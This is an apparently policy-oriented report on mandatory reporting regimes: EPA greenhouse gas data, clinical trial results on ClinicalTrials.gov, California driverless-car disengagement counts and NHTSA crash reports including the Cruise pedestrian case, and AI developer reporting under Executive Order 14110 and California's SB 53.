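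In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 of the programme's 47 categories. Part of the remaining category, oil and gas, would have stayed in place, but companies would not have had to report again until 2034. The agency argued that collecting some of the data served no statutory purpose. Because it had created the reporting duties by regulation, it could try to remove them by regulation, without a vote in Congress.

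Many businesses asked the EPA to keep at least part of the programme. National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026) explains that companies used the data to satisfy foreign governments' rules and to show that their products caused relatively low emissions. Two senators from opposite parties, Kevin Cramer of North Dakota and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, also urged the EPA to withdraw its proposal. They feared that it would harm investment in carbon capture and make American energy exports less competitive. The National Association of Manufacturers' *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program's Future* (2026) records that the association asked for a later reporting deadline.

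Oil and gas companies wanted to keep the programme but opposed its new method for calculating methane emissions. The EPA had revised the method under President Biden, and the change would reveal pollution that companies had not previously reported. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) used documents obtained under freedom of information law to show that the industry had lobbied to weaken the new method. One analyst told a private trade meeting in 2023 that it would be a "major PR headache". In 2025 a consultant predicted that some companies' reported methane would rise by four to ten times, though another later put the increase at roughly 16%. Either increase would come from the change in method, not from companies leaking more gas.

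These companies had accepted who would receive their figures and that the figures would be made public, but only if they were calculated in a way that suited the companies. Edward Maibach, an expert on climate communication at George Mason University, told Santarsiero that oil and gas executives will always prefer weak rules they already meet to no rules, because opposing all rules would show that nobody should trust them. That explanation is too cynical to account for every company's support, because an exporter that must prove its emissions to a foreign government needs official data.

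By late October 2026 the EPA had still not decided on its proposal. In February it had moved the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions from March to 30 October. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) describes the change as giving flexibility while the agency worked on the proposal. On 14 October the EPA postponed the deadline again, to 10 March 2027. According to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026), the agency said it needed more time to consider over 50,000 comments and that its electronic reporting system wasn't ready. EPA head Lee Zeldin reportedly indicated that the agency had not yet settled what a final rule would cover.

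On 22 October, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Environmental Integrity Project sued over the second delay. The duty to report remained in force, but nobody had to supply the 2025 figures yet. Companies' support for the programme had not prevented the proposal, though it may help explain why the EPA was slow to finalise it.

The delay has already affected the states. At least nine have programmes that refer to the federal rules, and some depend on them. New Jersey tells gas utilities to use the EPA's measurement methods without specifying a version, so its requirement could become obsolete if the EPA repeals them. California cites versions by date, which protects it from later changes. Colorado had relied on the federal reporting system to collect its data. When that system wasn't ready for the 2025 figures, the state wrote its own forms and kept its October deadline.

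## Clinical trial results in the United States

Almost two decades after Congress ordered the sponsors of clinical trials (the companies, universities and doctors responsible for them) to post their results, thousands of results are still missing. A missing result is even easier to spot than a factory's failure to report its toxic releases, which the EPA can prove fairly easily. A public register lists the trial and shows whether its results are there. Many sponsors test their own products, as AI developers do, and have an obvious reason to withhold bad results.

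### How unpublished trials mislead doctors

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, sees the trials that support an application to sell a drug, while doctors see only what sponsors make public. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) compared the trials the FDA saw with the journal articles about them for psychiatric and neurological drugs. Of 101 trials from before the law applied, 72 had positive results, and journals published all 72 without misleading readers. Of the other 29, ten were never published and seven were published with a misleading interpretation. If those seven looked like successes, a doctor who read every article would have counted 79 successes in 91 trials, or 87%, when the true rate was 71%.

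Doctors need trial results to choose treatments, and researchers combine them to write guidelines. MDedge's *Despite requirement, only 13% of clinical trials report results* notes that missing results can also endanger volunteers in later trials of similar treatments, who don't learn of the risks.

### What sponsors must post, and when

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, runs this register, but the FDA enforces the law. The law covers trials in which researchers assign people to a treatment that the FDA regulates, and the trials must have some connection with the United States (Gottfried, 2026, *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial*). It excludes phase 1 drug trials, which are the earliest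 tests in people, and small feasibility studies of devices. Most of the half a million studies on the register are not covered.

Results are due one year after the primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. The sponsor fills in tables showing how many people entered and left the trial, who they were, how they fared on the main and secondary outcomes, and what adverse events they had. The sponsor must report these results whether or not the product reaches the market. It can apply to delay them if the FDA has not yet approved the product, or ask for an extension for another good reason.

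At first, sponsors and researchers disagreed about which trials the act covered. The government settled the question with a detailed rule that took effect in January 2017, almost ten years after the act, and the first results under it were due a year later. In February 2020, a federal court extended the duty to trials from the years between the act and the rule. The maximum fine, originally $10,000 a day, has risen with inflation to $15,107, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial*. A sponsor can also lose federal research grants.

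### How many sponsors report

Sponsors must register a trial as well as post its results, so outsiders can count the results that are missing. Nobody can do the same for Danish pilots' near misses, because the total number is unknown. Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues (2015) made the first large count of missing trial results in *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*. They used an algorithm to identify 13,327 trials that had ended between January 2008 and August 2012 and that the law very probably covered.

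For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) could use the clearer criteria in the 2017 rule. In September 2019 they downloaded all 316,342 trials on the register. Removing those that the law did not cover, those not yet due and those with permission to report late left 4,209. The latest count comes from the FDA (2026), which analysed trials past their deadline and highly likely to fall under the law.

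| Count | Trials | Reported within a year | Reported at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Ended 2008–2012 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| DeVito and colleagues | Due by September 2019 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| FDA | Overdue by early 2026 | Not published | 70.4% |

The improvement is smaller than it looks. DeVito and colleagues point out that earlier studies wrongly included some trials that the law did not cover, which makes early compliance look worse than it was. The last column also tends to rise as trials age, because sponsors have had more time to post late results. In their own study, the share of trials reported on time had not improved since July 2018. The median time to report was 424 days, 59 days past the deadline, so many sponsors missed it only narrowly, but 1,523 trials had no results.

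Even so, sponsors report much more often when they have a duty to. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials at seven universities, including many that the law did not cover. Only 46% had results on the register, and 19% had no results published anywhere five years after their primary completion date. The study compares the 46% with a rate of 77% for trials under a legal or NIH duty to report. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 about 90% of the universities' completed trials had no results on the American register, and that the American law covered only four of these unreported trials.

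Zou and colleagues found the largest change. In their study, 10% of trials had results on the register before the law applied, and all 41 did afterwards. Every unsuccessful trial after the law was published, though there were only six. The study covers only drugs that won approval, whose makers were dealing with the FDA at the time, so it is weak evidence of how companies report trials of drugs they have abandoned.

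Posted results can also be wrong. In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) compared late-stage trials in leading journals with their entries in the register and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the trials. The comparison doesn't show which version was wrong. Earlier research cited by DeVito and colleagues found that the register was generally more complete than the journals.

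### Companies and universities

In most studies, companies report trial results more often than universities do, even though companies have the greater financial interest in hiding a failure. In the 2015 study, 41.5% of industry-funded trials had reported results five years after they ended, compared with 38.9% of NIH-funded trials and 27.7% of trials with other academic funding. These figures come from a Duke University press release that Mad in America quotes.

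After adjusting for differences such as the type of trial and the sponsor's experience, DeVito and colleagues found that a company's odds of reporting on time were about three times those of a university or other non-government sponsor. If a university had an even chance of reporting on time, a similar company would have about a 75% chance. Experience made a bigger difference. Sponsors with the most trials on the register had almost 12 times the odds of those with the fewest. The US government did worst, reporting only 31.4% of its own trials on time.

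A large company can assign the reporting of results to permanent staff who do it many times a year, whereas a university doctor may do it once in several years. Large companies also need the FDA's approval for their next product, which probably makes them more careful to obey the agency. But overdue industry trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported. Some of these companies may have been hiding bad results, and others may have closed.

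Cancer trials show a different pattern. *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period* found that 64.0% of NIH-funded trials had reported results, compared with 55.8% of industry-funded trials. Trials with other academic or charitable funding had a lower reporting rate than either group. This study grouped trials by funder, while DeVito and colleagues grouped them by the legally responsible party, which is often a university when NIH funds the trial.

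### Why so many sponsors missed the deadline

Few sponsors had reason to fear a penalty. In May 2018 an FDA analyst wrote to DeVito and colleagues that the agency wanted "voluntary compliance with the law without having to resort to legal action" and would concentrate on higher-risk trials, trials important to public health and repeat offenders. The researchers estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but found no sign that the FDA had collected any.

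The FDA's procedure also gives sponsors several chances to comply. The agency first sends a preliminary notice asking the sponsor to correct the problem within 30 days. If the results are still missing, it can publish a notice of noncompliance, which allows another 30 days. It decides whether to seek a fine only after that, according to Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020). A sponsor can therefore ignore the deadline and the first notice, post its results after the second, and probably pay nothing.

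A sponsor's expected cost from a fine is roughly the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A fine of $15,107 a day for 100 days comes to about $1.5 million, but with a one in a thousand chance of paying, the expected cost is about $1,500. Staff time to prepare the tables could easily cost more. Fines in AI reporting laws will likewise deter developers only if developers expect to pay them.

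The results were useful to doctors and researchers, but they had no way to make sponsors post them. Diners can avoid a restaurant with a C grade in its window, but a doctor who finds no results for a drug can't tell whether the trial went badly or the paperwork is late, and may not know that the trial took place. Posting a bad result also brings the sponsor only bad publicity. Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, complained in 2026 that companies were too often suppressing unfavourable results, and said they had an ethical duty to publish regardless of the effect on their share price.

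It was often unclear who within a university had to report a trial's results. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that the sponsor is normally responsible but can pass the duty to the doctor leading the trial. The FDA has therefore sent letters to individual doctors as well as to institutions such as Georgetown University Medical Center. A trial can also involve several hospitals and pharmacies, and National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) lists confusion over who must supply which data among the common reasons for failing to comply.

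### What the FDA has done since

The FDA has slowly become more active. Its *Pre-Notices for Potential Noncompliance* lists about 170 preliminary notices from 2013 to September 2024. None is dated between March 2016 and February 2020, so the FDA apparently sent no notices during the first two years in which results were due under the new rule. The number of notices then rose but remained small compared with the 1,523 missing results of 2019.

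At first the FDA kept these letters private. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, petitioned the agency to publish them and to fine sponsors that failed to comply. In 2024 the FDA agreed to publish the letters but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion over enforcement, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

By July 2026, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* listed only eight of the more serious notices of noncompliance, the earliest from April 2021, and no fines. In the seven cases where the FDA's lists date both letters, the agency sent the notice between about nine months and just over two years after an initial letter that had asked for results within 30 days.

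On 30 March 2026 the FDA took a broader approach by sending reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. Citeline's *The FDA and trial results* criticizes the agency for apparently including trials with valid permission to delay and trials whose results the register's staff were still checking. The reminders carried no penalty, but the FDA said it might take further action later.

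In October 2026 the FDA sent notices of noncompliance to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting* (Russo, 2026). The FDA's earlier letter to Duchesnay concerned a trial that tested Diclegis, a drug for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy, in pregnant adolescents. Doctors who treat these patients would want to know the results.

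### What raised reporting

The FDA's preliminary notices may get recipients to comply. Of the roughly 170 it sent, only seven had led to a listed notice of noncompliance by July 2026. Many of the other recipients probably posted their results or showed that the law did not apply. But the FDA closes some cases without getting results, for example when a company no longer exists, and other cases may still have been open.

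Because the register is public, outsiders can help the FDA check compliance. DeVito and colleagues built a website, the FDAAA TrialsTracker, that names every overdue trial, ranks sponsors and estimates the fines the government could have charged. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford still runs it, and the institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* shows data from November 2026. There is little evidence that the tracker reduces non-compliance. Its developers described it in 2018, and compliance stayed flat from July of that year until their study ended 14 months later.

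UAEM used the tracker to contact 39 sponsors with many overdue trials. According to UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis*, the sponsors' compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026. Some improved noticeably, while others got worse. UAEM does not report a comparison with sponsors it did not contact, so this small rise may have had other causes.

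Pressure from inside an institution may do more. Stanford University's medical school began sending department chairs regular reports on overdue trials and set up a central office to help researchers. *Improving ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* (2018) describes a "dramatic turnaround" within 17 months, though Patton, Basaca and Brown, who wrote it, were assessing their own university's programme. Still, the approach addresses unclear responsibility, because a department chair can ask a particular doctor why a result is late.

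Funders can put similar pressure on researchers, who will want another grant. NIH requires every trial it funds to post results, including phase 1 trials, which the law does not cover. In the cancer study, NIH-funded trials reported more often than trials with other academic funding, which suggests that the requirement helps. However, NIH may fund larger or better organised trials, which would be more likely to report anyway.

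### Burden and confidentiality

Monique Anderson, who led the 2015 study, told The Hospitalist that a lack of resources could be one reason for late reporting. The burden is heaviest for small sponsors. Half of the trials that DeVito and colleagues studied had 57 participants or fewer, yet their sponsors had to fill in the same kinds of table as a company with thousands of patients. But a research team has to analyse its data anyway to learn anything from the trial. Large sponsors' success also suggests that trained staff can manage the work. The University of Oxford published a proposal that universities appoint a senior "transparency officer" to help researchers report, and count complete reporting when they assess academics' work.

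Confidentiality is a stronger objection when a product isn't yet on sale, because early results could help competitors. The law therefore lets sponsors delay reporting. In September 2019, 666 trials had permission to delay, about one in seven of those that would otherwise have been due. The permission is temporary, so it protects a company's lead without letting the company withhold the results permanently. But doctors who already use the drug for another illness must also wait for the results.

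Confidentiality also makes compliance with the law harder to check. The register doesn't show whether a trial is part of an application for FDA approval, and for some trials that determines whether the law applies. DeVito and colleagues left these trials out to avoid wrongly accusing anyone. The FDA has the missing information, so only it can tell whether those sponsors have broken the law.

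## Driverless cars: disengagement counts and crash reports

Unlike clinical trials, car journeys have no public register, so an unreported crash leaves no visible gap. Two American reporting systems cover cars that drive themselves using AI. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) counted how many times test cars stopped driving themselves. Since 2021 the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has collected crash reports.

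### What California counted

The disengagement count began as a test log. Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) describes draft rules that would require companies to record when and why drivers shut off the automated system. The final rules required companies to send these records to California's DMV every year, along with the number of miles their cars had driven autonomously, and the DMV published them.

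The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defines a disengagement as a car leaving autonomous mode because the technology has failed or because safety requires the test driver to take over immediately. Taking over to park for lunch doesn't count. But when a driver brakes for a cyclist, they can't know whether the car would have braked a moment later, so companies had to decide for themselves which such takeovers counted.

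Google, whose car project later became Waymo, told the California DMV in its first report that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. It reported 341 disengagements. It replayed its drivers' interventions in a simulator to decide which had been necessary. A company without a good simulator, or with more cautious lawyers, might have reported far more. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains its latest rules, describes the old rule more broadly than the rule's own wording does, as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones.

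### Why the more cautious tester looked worse

Suppose two companies each test identical software for 10,000 miles on the same city streets. Each company encounters 20 situations in which the car will crash unless the driver takes over. Company A tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt. They take over in all 20, and also 80 times when the car would not have crashed. Company B tells its drivers to wait until a crash looks imminent. They never take over unnecessarily, but twice they react too late. Company B then tests the same software in a quiet suburb.

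| | Company A, city | Company B, city | Company B, suburb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Dangerous situations | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Necessary takeovers | 20 | 18 | 4 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Miles per disengagement | 100 | 556 | 2,500 |

Company B looks more than five times better than company A on the same streets, although only company B's cars crashed. Moving to the suburb improves company B's figure by another four and a half times without any change to the software. Company A could raise its own figure from 100 to 500 by simulating each takeover afterwards and leaving out the 80 unnecessary ones. That is a defensible reading of the rule.

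Journalists still divided miles by disengagements and published rankings every year, and investors had few other public figures for comparing companies. In 2019 the Chinese company Baidu ranked first, with one disengagement every 18,050 miles, compared with one every 13,219 miles for Waymo. But Baidu's figure came from only six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, while Waymo's cars had driven 1.45 million miles. As with the surgeon who lost six patients, six events are compatible with a long-run average of about two to 13. Baidu's true figure could have been as low as 8,300 miles per disengagement or as high as 49,000, even if both companies had counted in the same way on the same roads.

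Companies objected to disengagement counts more than to reporting itself. Kyle Vogt, co-founder of the driverless taxi company Cruise, argued in a 2020 essay called "The Disengagement Myth" that the figures did not show whether a car was ready for commercial use. Waymo also said that the figures gave no useful insight into its system. Both companies usually ranked near the top, so their objections were not just excuses for poor results.

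### What California collects now

When the California DMV proposed new rules in April 2025, it planned to expand disengagement reporting, which the industry collectively opposed. The DMV gave way in December, and its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* accepts the argument that disengagement reports had included many routine events unrelated to safety. The DMV adopted the final rules on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, calls them the most significant update since 2018.

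Companies must now report a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving, but only when a test driver takes over in response. They no longer have to report precautionary takeovers. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), they must also report hard braking, miles travelled and occasions when a car gets stuck. The exact duties depend on the type of permit.

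Under the new measure, company A would have no reason to discourage cautious drivers. But each company still has to judge whether a takeover followed a malfunction, and it can improve its figure by calling more takeovers precautionary. Hard braking is easier to define because the car's instruments record it, but the count includes cases where the car was right to brake, such as for a child. The DMV dropped a proposal that companies explain the cause of each braking event because collecting the information would have taken too much work, though it can still ask about particular incidents.

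The rules also give the DMV evidence from sources other than the companies. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

### The federal order on crashes

NHTSA chose to collect reports of crashes, which are more clearly defined than disengagements. On 29 June 2021 it served its Standing General Order on 108 companies, including carmakers, software developers and ride-hailing firms, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's taxis, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A Level 2 driver assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers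 and controls speed, but the driver must pay attention throughout.

A company must report a crash on a public road if either system was on during the crash or at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the system switched itself off just before impact. Under the original order, companies had one day to report a crash if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, inflated an air bag or left a vehicle needing a tow. They had to update the report after ten days. For automated driving systems, they also had to report all other crashes monthly. In 2023 NHTSA amended the order to make some changes the industry had requested and to include existing practices, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). The amended order gave companies five days instead of one to report a crash that did nothing worse than inflate an air bag or leave a vehicle needing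 a tow.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, sets a maximum penalty of $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. A company can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA publishes everything else except personal details.

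Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objected that the written account helps researchers understand how a crash happened, and that companies should rarely be able to hide what happened on a public road. NHTSA tells companies to redact only specific trade secrets. But it withholds any information a company properly claims is confidential until the agency's lawyers rule on the claim, so readers may wait a long time to learn whether the redaction was justified.

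### Crash counts without mileage

The federal order doesn't require companies to report how many cars they have or how far those cars travelled. Suppose one company reports 50 crashes in 25 million miles and another reports ten in two million. The first has two crashes per million miles and the second has five, but the public data show only the crash counts. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where it publishes the data, warns about this problem.

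Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and uses it to argue that its cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A company with a worse record has less reason to do so. California's disengagement reports included mileage from the start, which shows that mileage alone isn't enough. A fair comparison would also have to separate city streets from motorways and cars with test drivers from cars without them.

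Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they detect, which distorts the figures further, as it did for the two hypothetical firms in the first section. When NHTSA first published crash data for Level 2 driver-assistance systems in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes. Tesla had many cars with these systems on the road, and the cars sent crash data to the company automatically. Many other manufacturers learned of a crash only if the owner complained and mentioned that the system was on.

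The order makes this worse by requiring a company to report a crash only after it receives "notice" of it. The definition of notice is broad enough to include news stories and unverified allegations, but a company doesn't have to look for crashes. Consumer Reports cites two fatal crashes that the National Transportation Safety Board investigated, both involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from a social media post two weeks after it happened, and of the Philadelphia crash when the investigators contacted the company a month after it happened. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that programme to transmit crash data.

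Consumer Reports wants companies to be required to report any crash they have the technical ability to detect. Under the current order, a manufacturer that leaves its cars unconnected still complies.

### From crash reports to recalls

NHTSA uses the reports to find defects. It can investigate a manufacturer and seek a recall, and a handful of similar crashes can be enough to open an investigation. In October 2024 it opened one covering about 2.4 million Teslas after finding four reports of crashes in glare, fog or dust while the company's Full Self-Driving system was on. In one of those crashes, the Tesla killed a pedestrian. Earlier that year NHTSA had used crash reports and public sources to begin investigating Waymo over collisions with gates, chains and similar objects. Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 to record a software fix.

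The missing mileage matters less for finding faults. If several cars hit the same kind of gate, an engineer can look for the fault without knowing how many gates the fleet passed safely. NHTSA can also request mileage once it opens an investigation. It describes its crash-reporting order as an early warning system that was never meant to produce "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies. But it publishes the data every month, so other people will make those comparisons anyway.

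The order would miss a dangerous fault that hasn't yet caused a crash. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, and that its cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. If a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, the company has no crash to report. NHTSA can investigate such events if it learns of them elsewhere, but unlike Danish aviation, it doesn't require anyone to report them.

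### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi started to pull over, as it was designed to do after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries, and the human driver fled.

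The next day, Cruise met several regulators and city officials. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by then. Staff at the meetings did not mention it. They said afterwards that they had meant to rely on the video to show it, but poor internet connections disrupted the video in some meetings, and officials may not have seen the end. Cruise also showed journalists a video that stopped before the dragging.

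Cruise omitted the dragging from the written report it sent NHTSA that day and from its update ten days after the crash. Both described a collision that another driver had caused. Cruise's own software was responsible for the dragging, and without that information NHTSA had little reason to suspect a defect.

The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It asked Cruise for the full video, received it on 13 October, and suspended the company's permits to operate without a driver on 24 October. Cruise insisted it had shown the DMV the whole video at their first meeting. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behave after a collision. Vogt, by then chief executive, resigned that month.

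| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, which licensed Cruise's paid rides | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine |

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish deliberate deception. But in a later criminal settlement, Cruise admitted to providing a false record intending to influence a federal investigation, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if the company met their conditions for three years. NHTSA's settlement also required Cruise to report how many vehicles it had and how far they travelled, which other companies still don't have to do.

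Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that had cost its owner, General Motors, billions. Losing its permits did far more damage, because Cruise could no longer carry passengers in driverless cars in California. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market.

Cruise had reported the crash on time, so a regulator that only checked whether companies filed their reports would have found nothing wrong. The company also had a complete recording of the crash from its cars. Regulators needed that recording, and they had to know enough to ask for it.

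### The June 2025 amendment

Before Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, Reuters reported that one of his transition teams had recommended abolishing the order, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025). NHTSA instead kept the order but reduced what companies had to report, starting on 16 June 2025.

| Event | Before | Since June 2025 |
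|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | One day, with an update after ten | Five days |
| Air bag inflates | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle needs towing | Five days | Five days, but automated driving systems only |
| Other crash of an automated driving system | Monthly | Monthly, with an exemption for some minor crashes |
| No crashes that month | Report saying so | No report |
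| Several companies responsible for one car | Each reports | Usually one reports |

The exemption applies when damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000, unless the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. If another driver bumps a stationary Waymo and causes $500 of damage, Waymo no longer has to report it.

In FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), the agency's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, presents the changes as a way for companies to develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* adds that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, although NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days, and that duplicate reports sometimes confused its investigators. NHTSA estimates that companies will now spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting,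 down from 31,319. Based on its estimate of labour costs, this saves the industry about $1.5 million a year, or roughly $14,000 for each of the 106 companies now named in the order.

The case for the longer deadline is fairly strong, because investigators don't need a report days before they will read it. NHTSA adds that most companies contact it directly after a serious crash anyway. Cruise also did so, but it didn't mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

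With the monthly report of no crashes gone, companies no longer have to state each month that they knew of no crashes, a claim that NHTSA could later prove false. The estimate of hours leaves out this drawback. Consumer Reports criticised the amendment for removing some reports without dealing with under-reporting.

The new thresholds also make trends harder to interpret, because a fall in reports after June 2025 could simply mean that companies stopped reporting minor crashes. California now has the same problem, since companies applying to test there without a driver must submit the crash reports they sent NHTSA.

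### What NHTSA has declined to add

Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* quotes NHTSA's plan for a permanent regulation, in which the agency would consider also requiring companies to report fleet numbers and mileage. Then, in spring 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on extending the current collection of reports for three years. Most comments supported an extension but also proposed changes.

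NHTSA rejected those changes for the time being in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May. It said that mileage would alter the purpose of the order, and that both mileage and near misses would increase the burden on companies. It kept the definition of notice and answered concerns about unconnected cars by saying that notice can come from any source. That doesn't help when notice comes two weeks late from a social media post, as it did in San Antonio.

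NHTSA still plans to turn the order into a regulation. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a November summary of the agency's recent work, covers proposals on tyres and vehicle lights but none on crash reporting. Until NHTSA adopts a regulation, the duty to report crashes depends on an order that the agency wrote itself and that expires in April 2028 unless renewed.

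Some commenters also asked for independent verification of the reports. NHTSA replied that this would delay reporting, and that it already compares the reports with police reports, news stories and complaints, and investigates further when necessary. NHTSA could avoid this delay by verifying reports after companies file them. For instance, it could require companies to submit the car's full recording after each report of a death or serious injury. In the Cruise case, the recording contained what the written reports left out.

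## What the law requires AI developers to report

The first American requirement that AI developers report safety information lasted less than 15 months. It came from an order, as did the requirement to report driverless car crashes.

### The federal duty that ended in 2025

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful AI models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that state laws later used the same threshold. The required reports mostly covered tests and precautions rather than outcomes. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous.

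In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The department said it would use the information to judge whether models were safe and reliable enough for the defence industry, whether hostile states could misuse them, and whether the government needed to encourage more development. But the proposal did not specify what test result would lead officials to act, much as the Head Start Bureau never decided what score was adequate.

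President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the department finished its rule. Three days later he signed an order directing agencies to remove regulatory barriers to AI, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. No statute specifically required the AI reports. Because only the government received them, few people outside it lost information they had been using.

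### Why California wanted reports

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required AI developers to adopt safety protocols before training and undergo independent audits. Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, explains that the experts recommended requiring developers to report harmful incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted both ideas. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

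Incident reports under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) are meant to help the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if models develop dangerous capabilities. Supporters also expected the law to inform later policy. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that legislators may choose ineffective rules if they act early but may leave the public exposed if they wait. They see SB 53 as a way to gather the evidence legislators lack. One member of their writing group now works for the state office that receives the reports, and another works for the AI developer Anthropic. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes disclosure, which California chose over limits on what models can do, as a foundation for future policy.

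Officials responding to a threat need warnings before anyone is hurt, but to write better laws, they need enough cases, including near misses, to see what usually goes wrong.

### Which developers SB 53 covers

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes any further training the developer adds to an earlier model. The law doesn't explain how to estimate it, but engineers often use this approximation for language models:

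operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters, which the law calls model weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just enough to qualify.

A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but the state can fine only large ones for failing to do so. A small company therefore faces no fine under this law, even if its model is very powerful.

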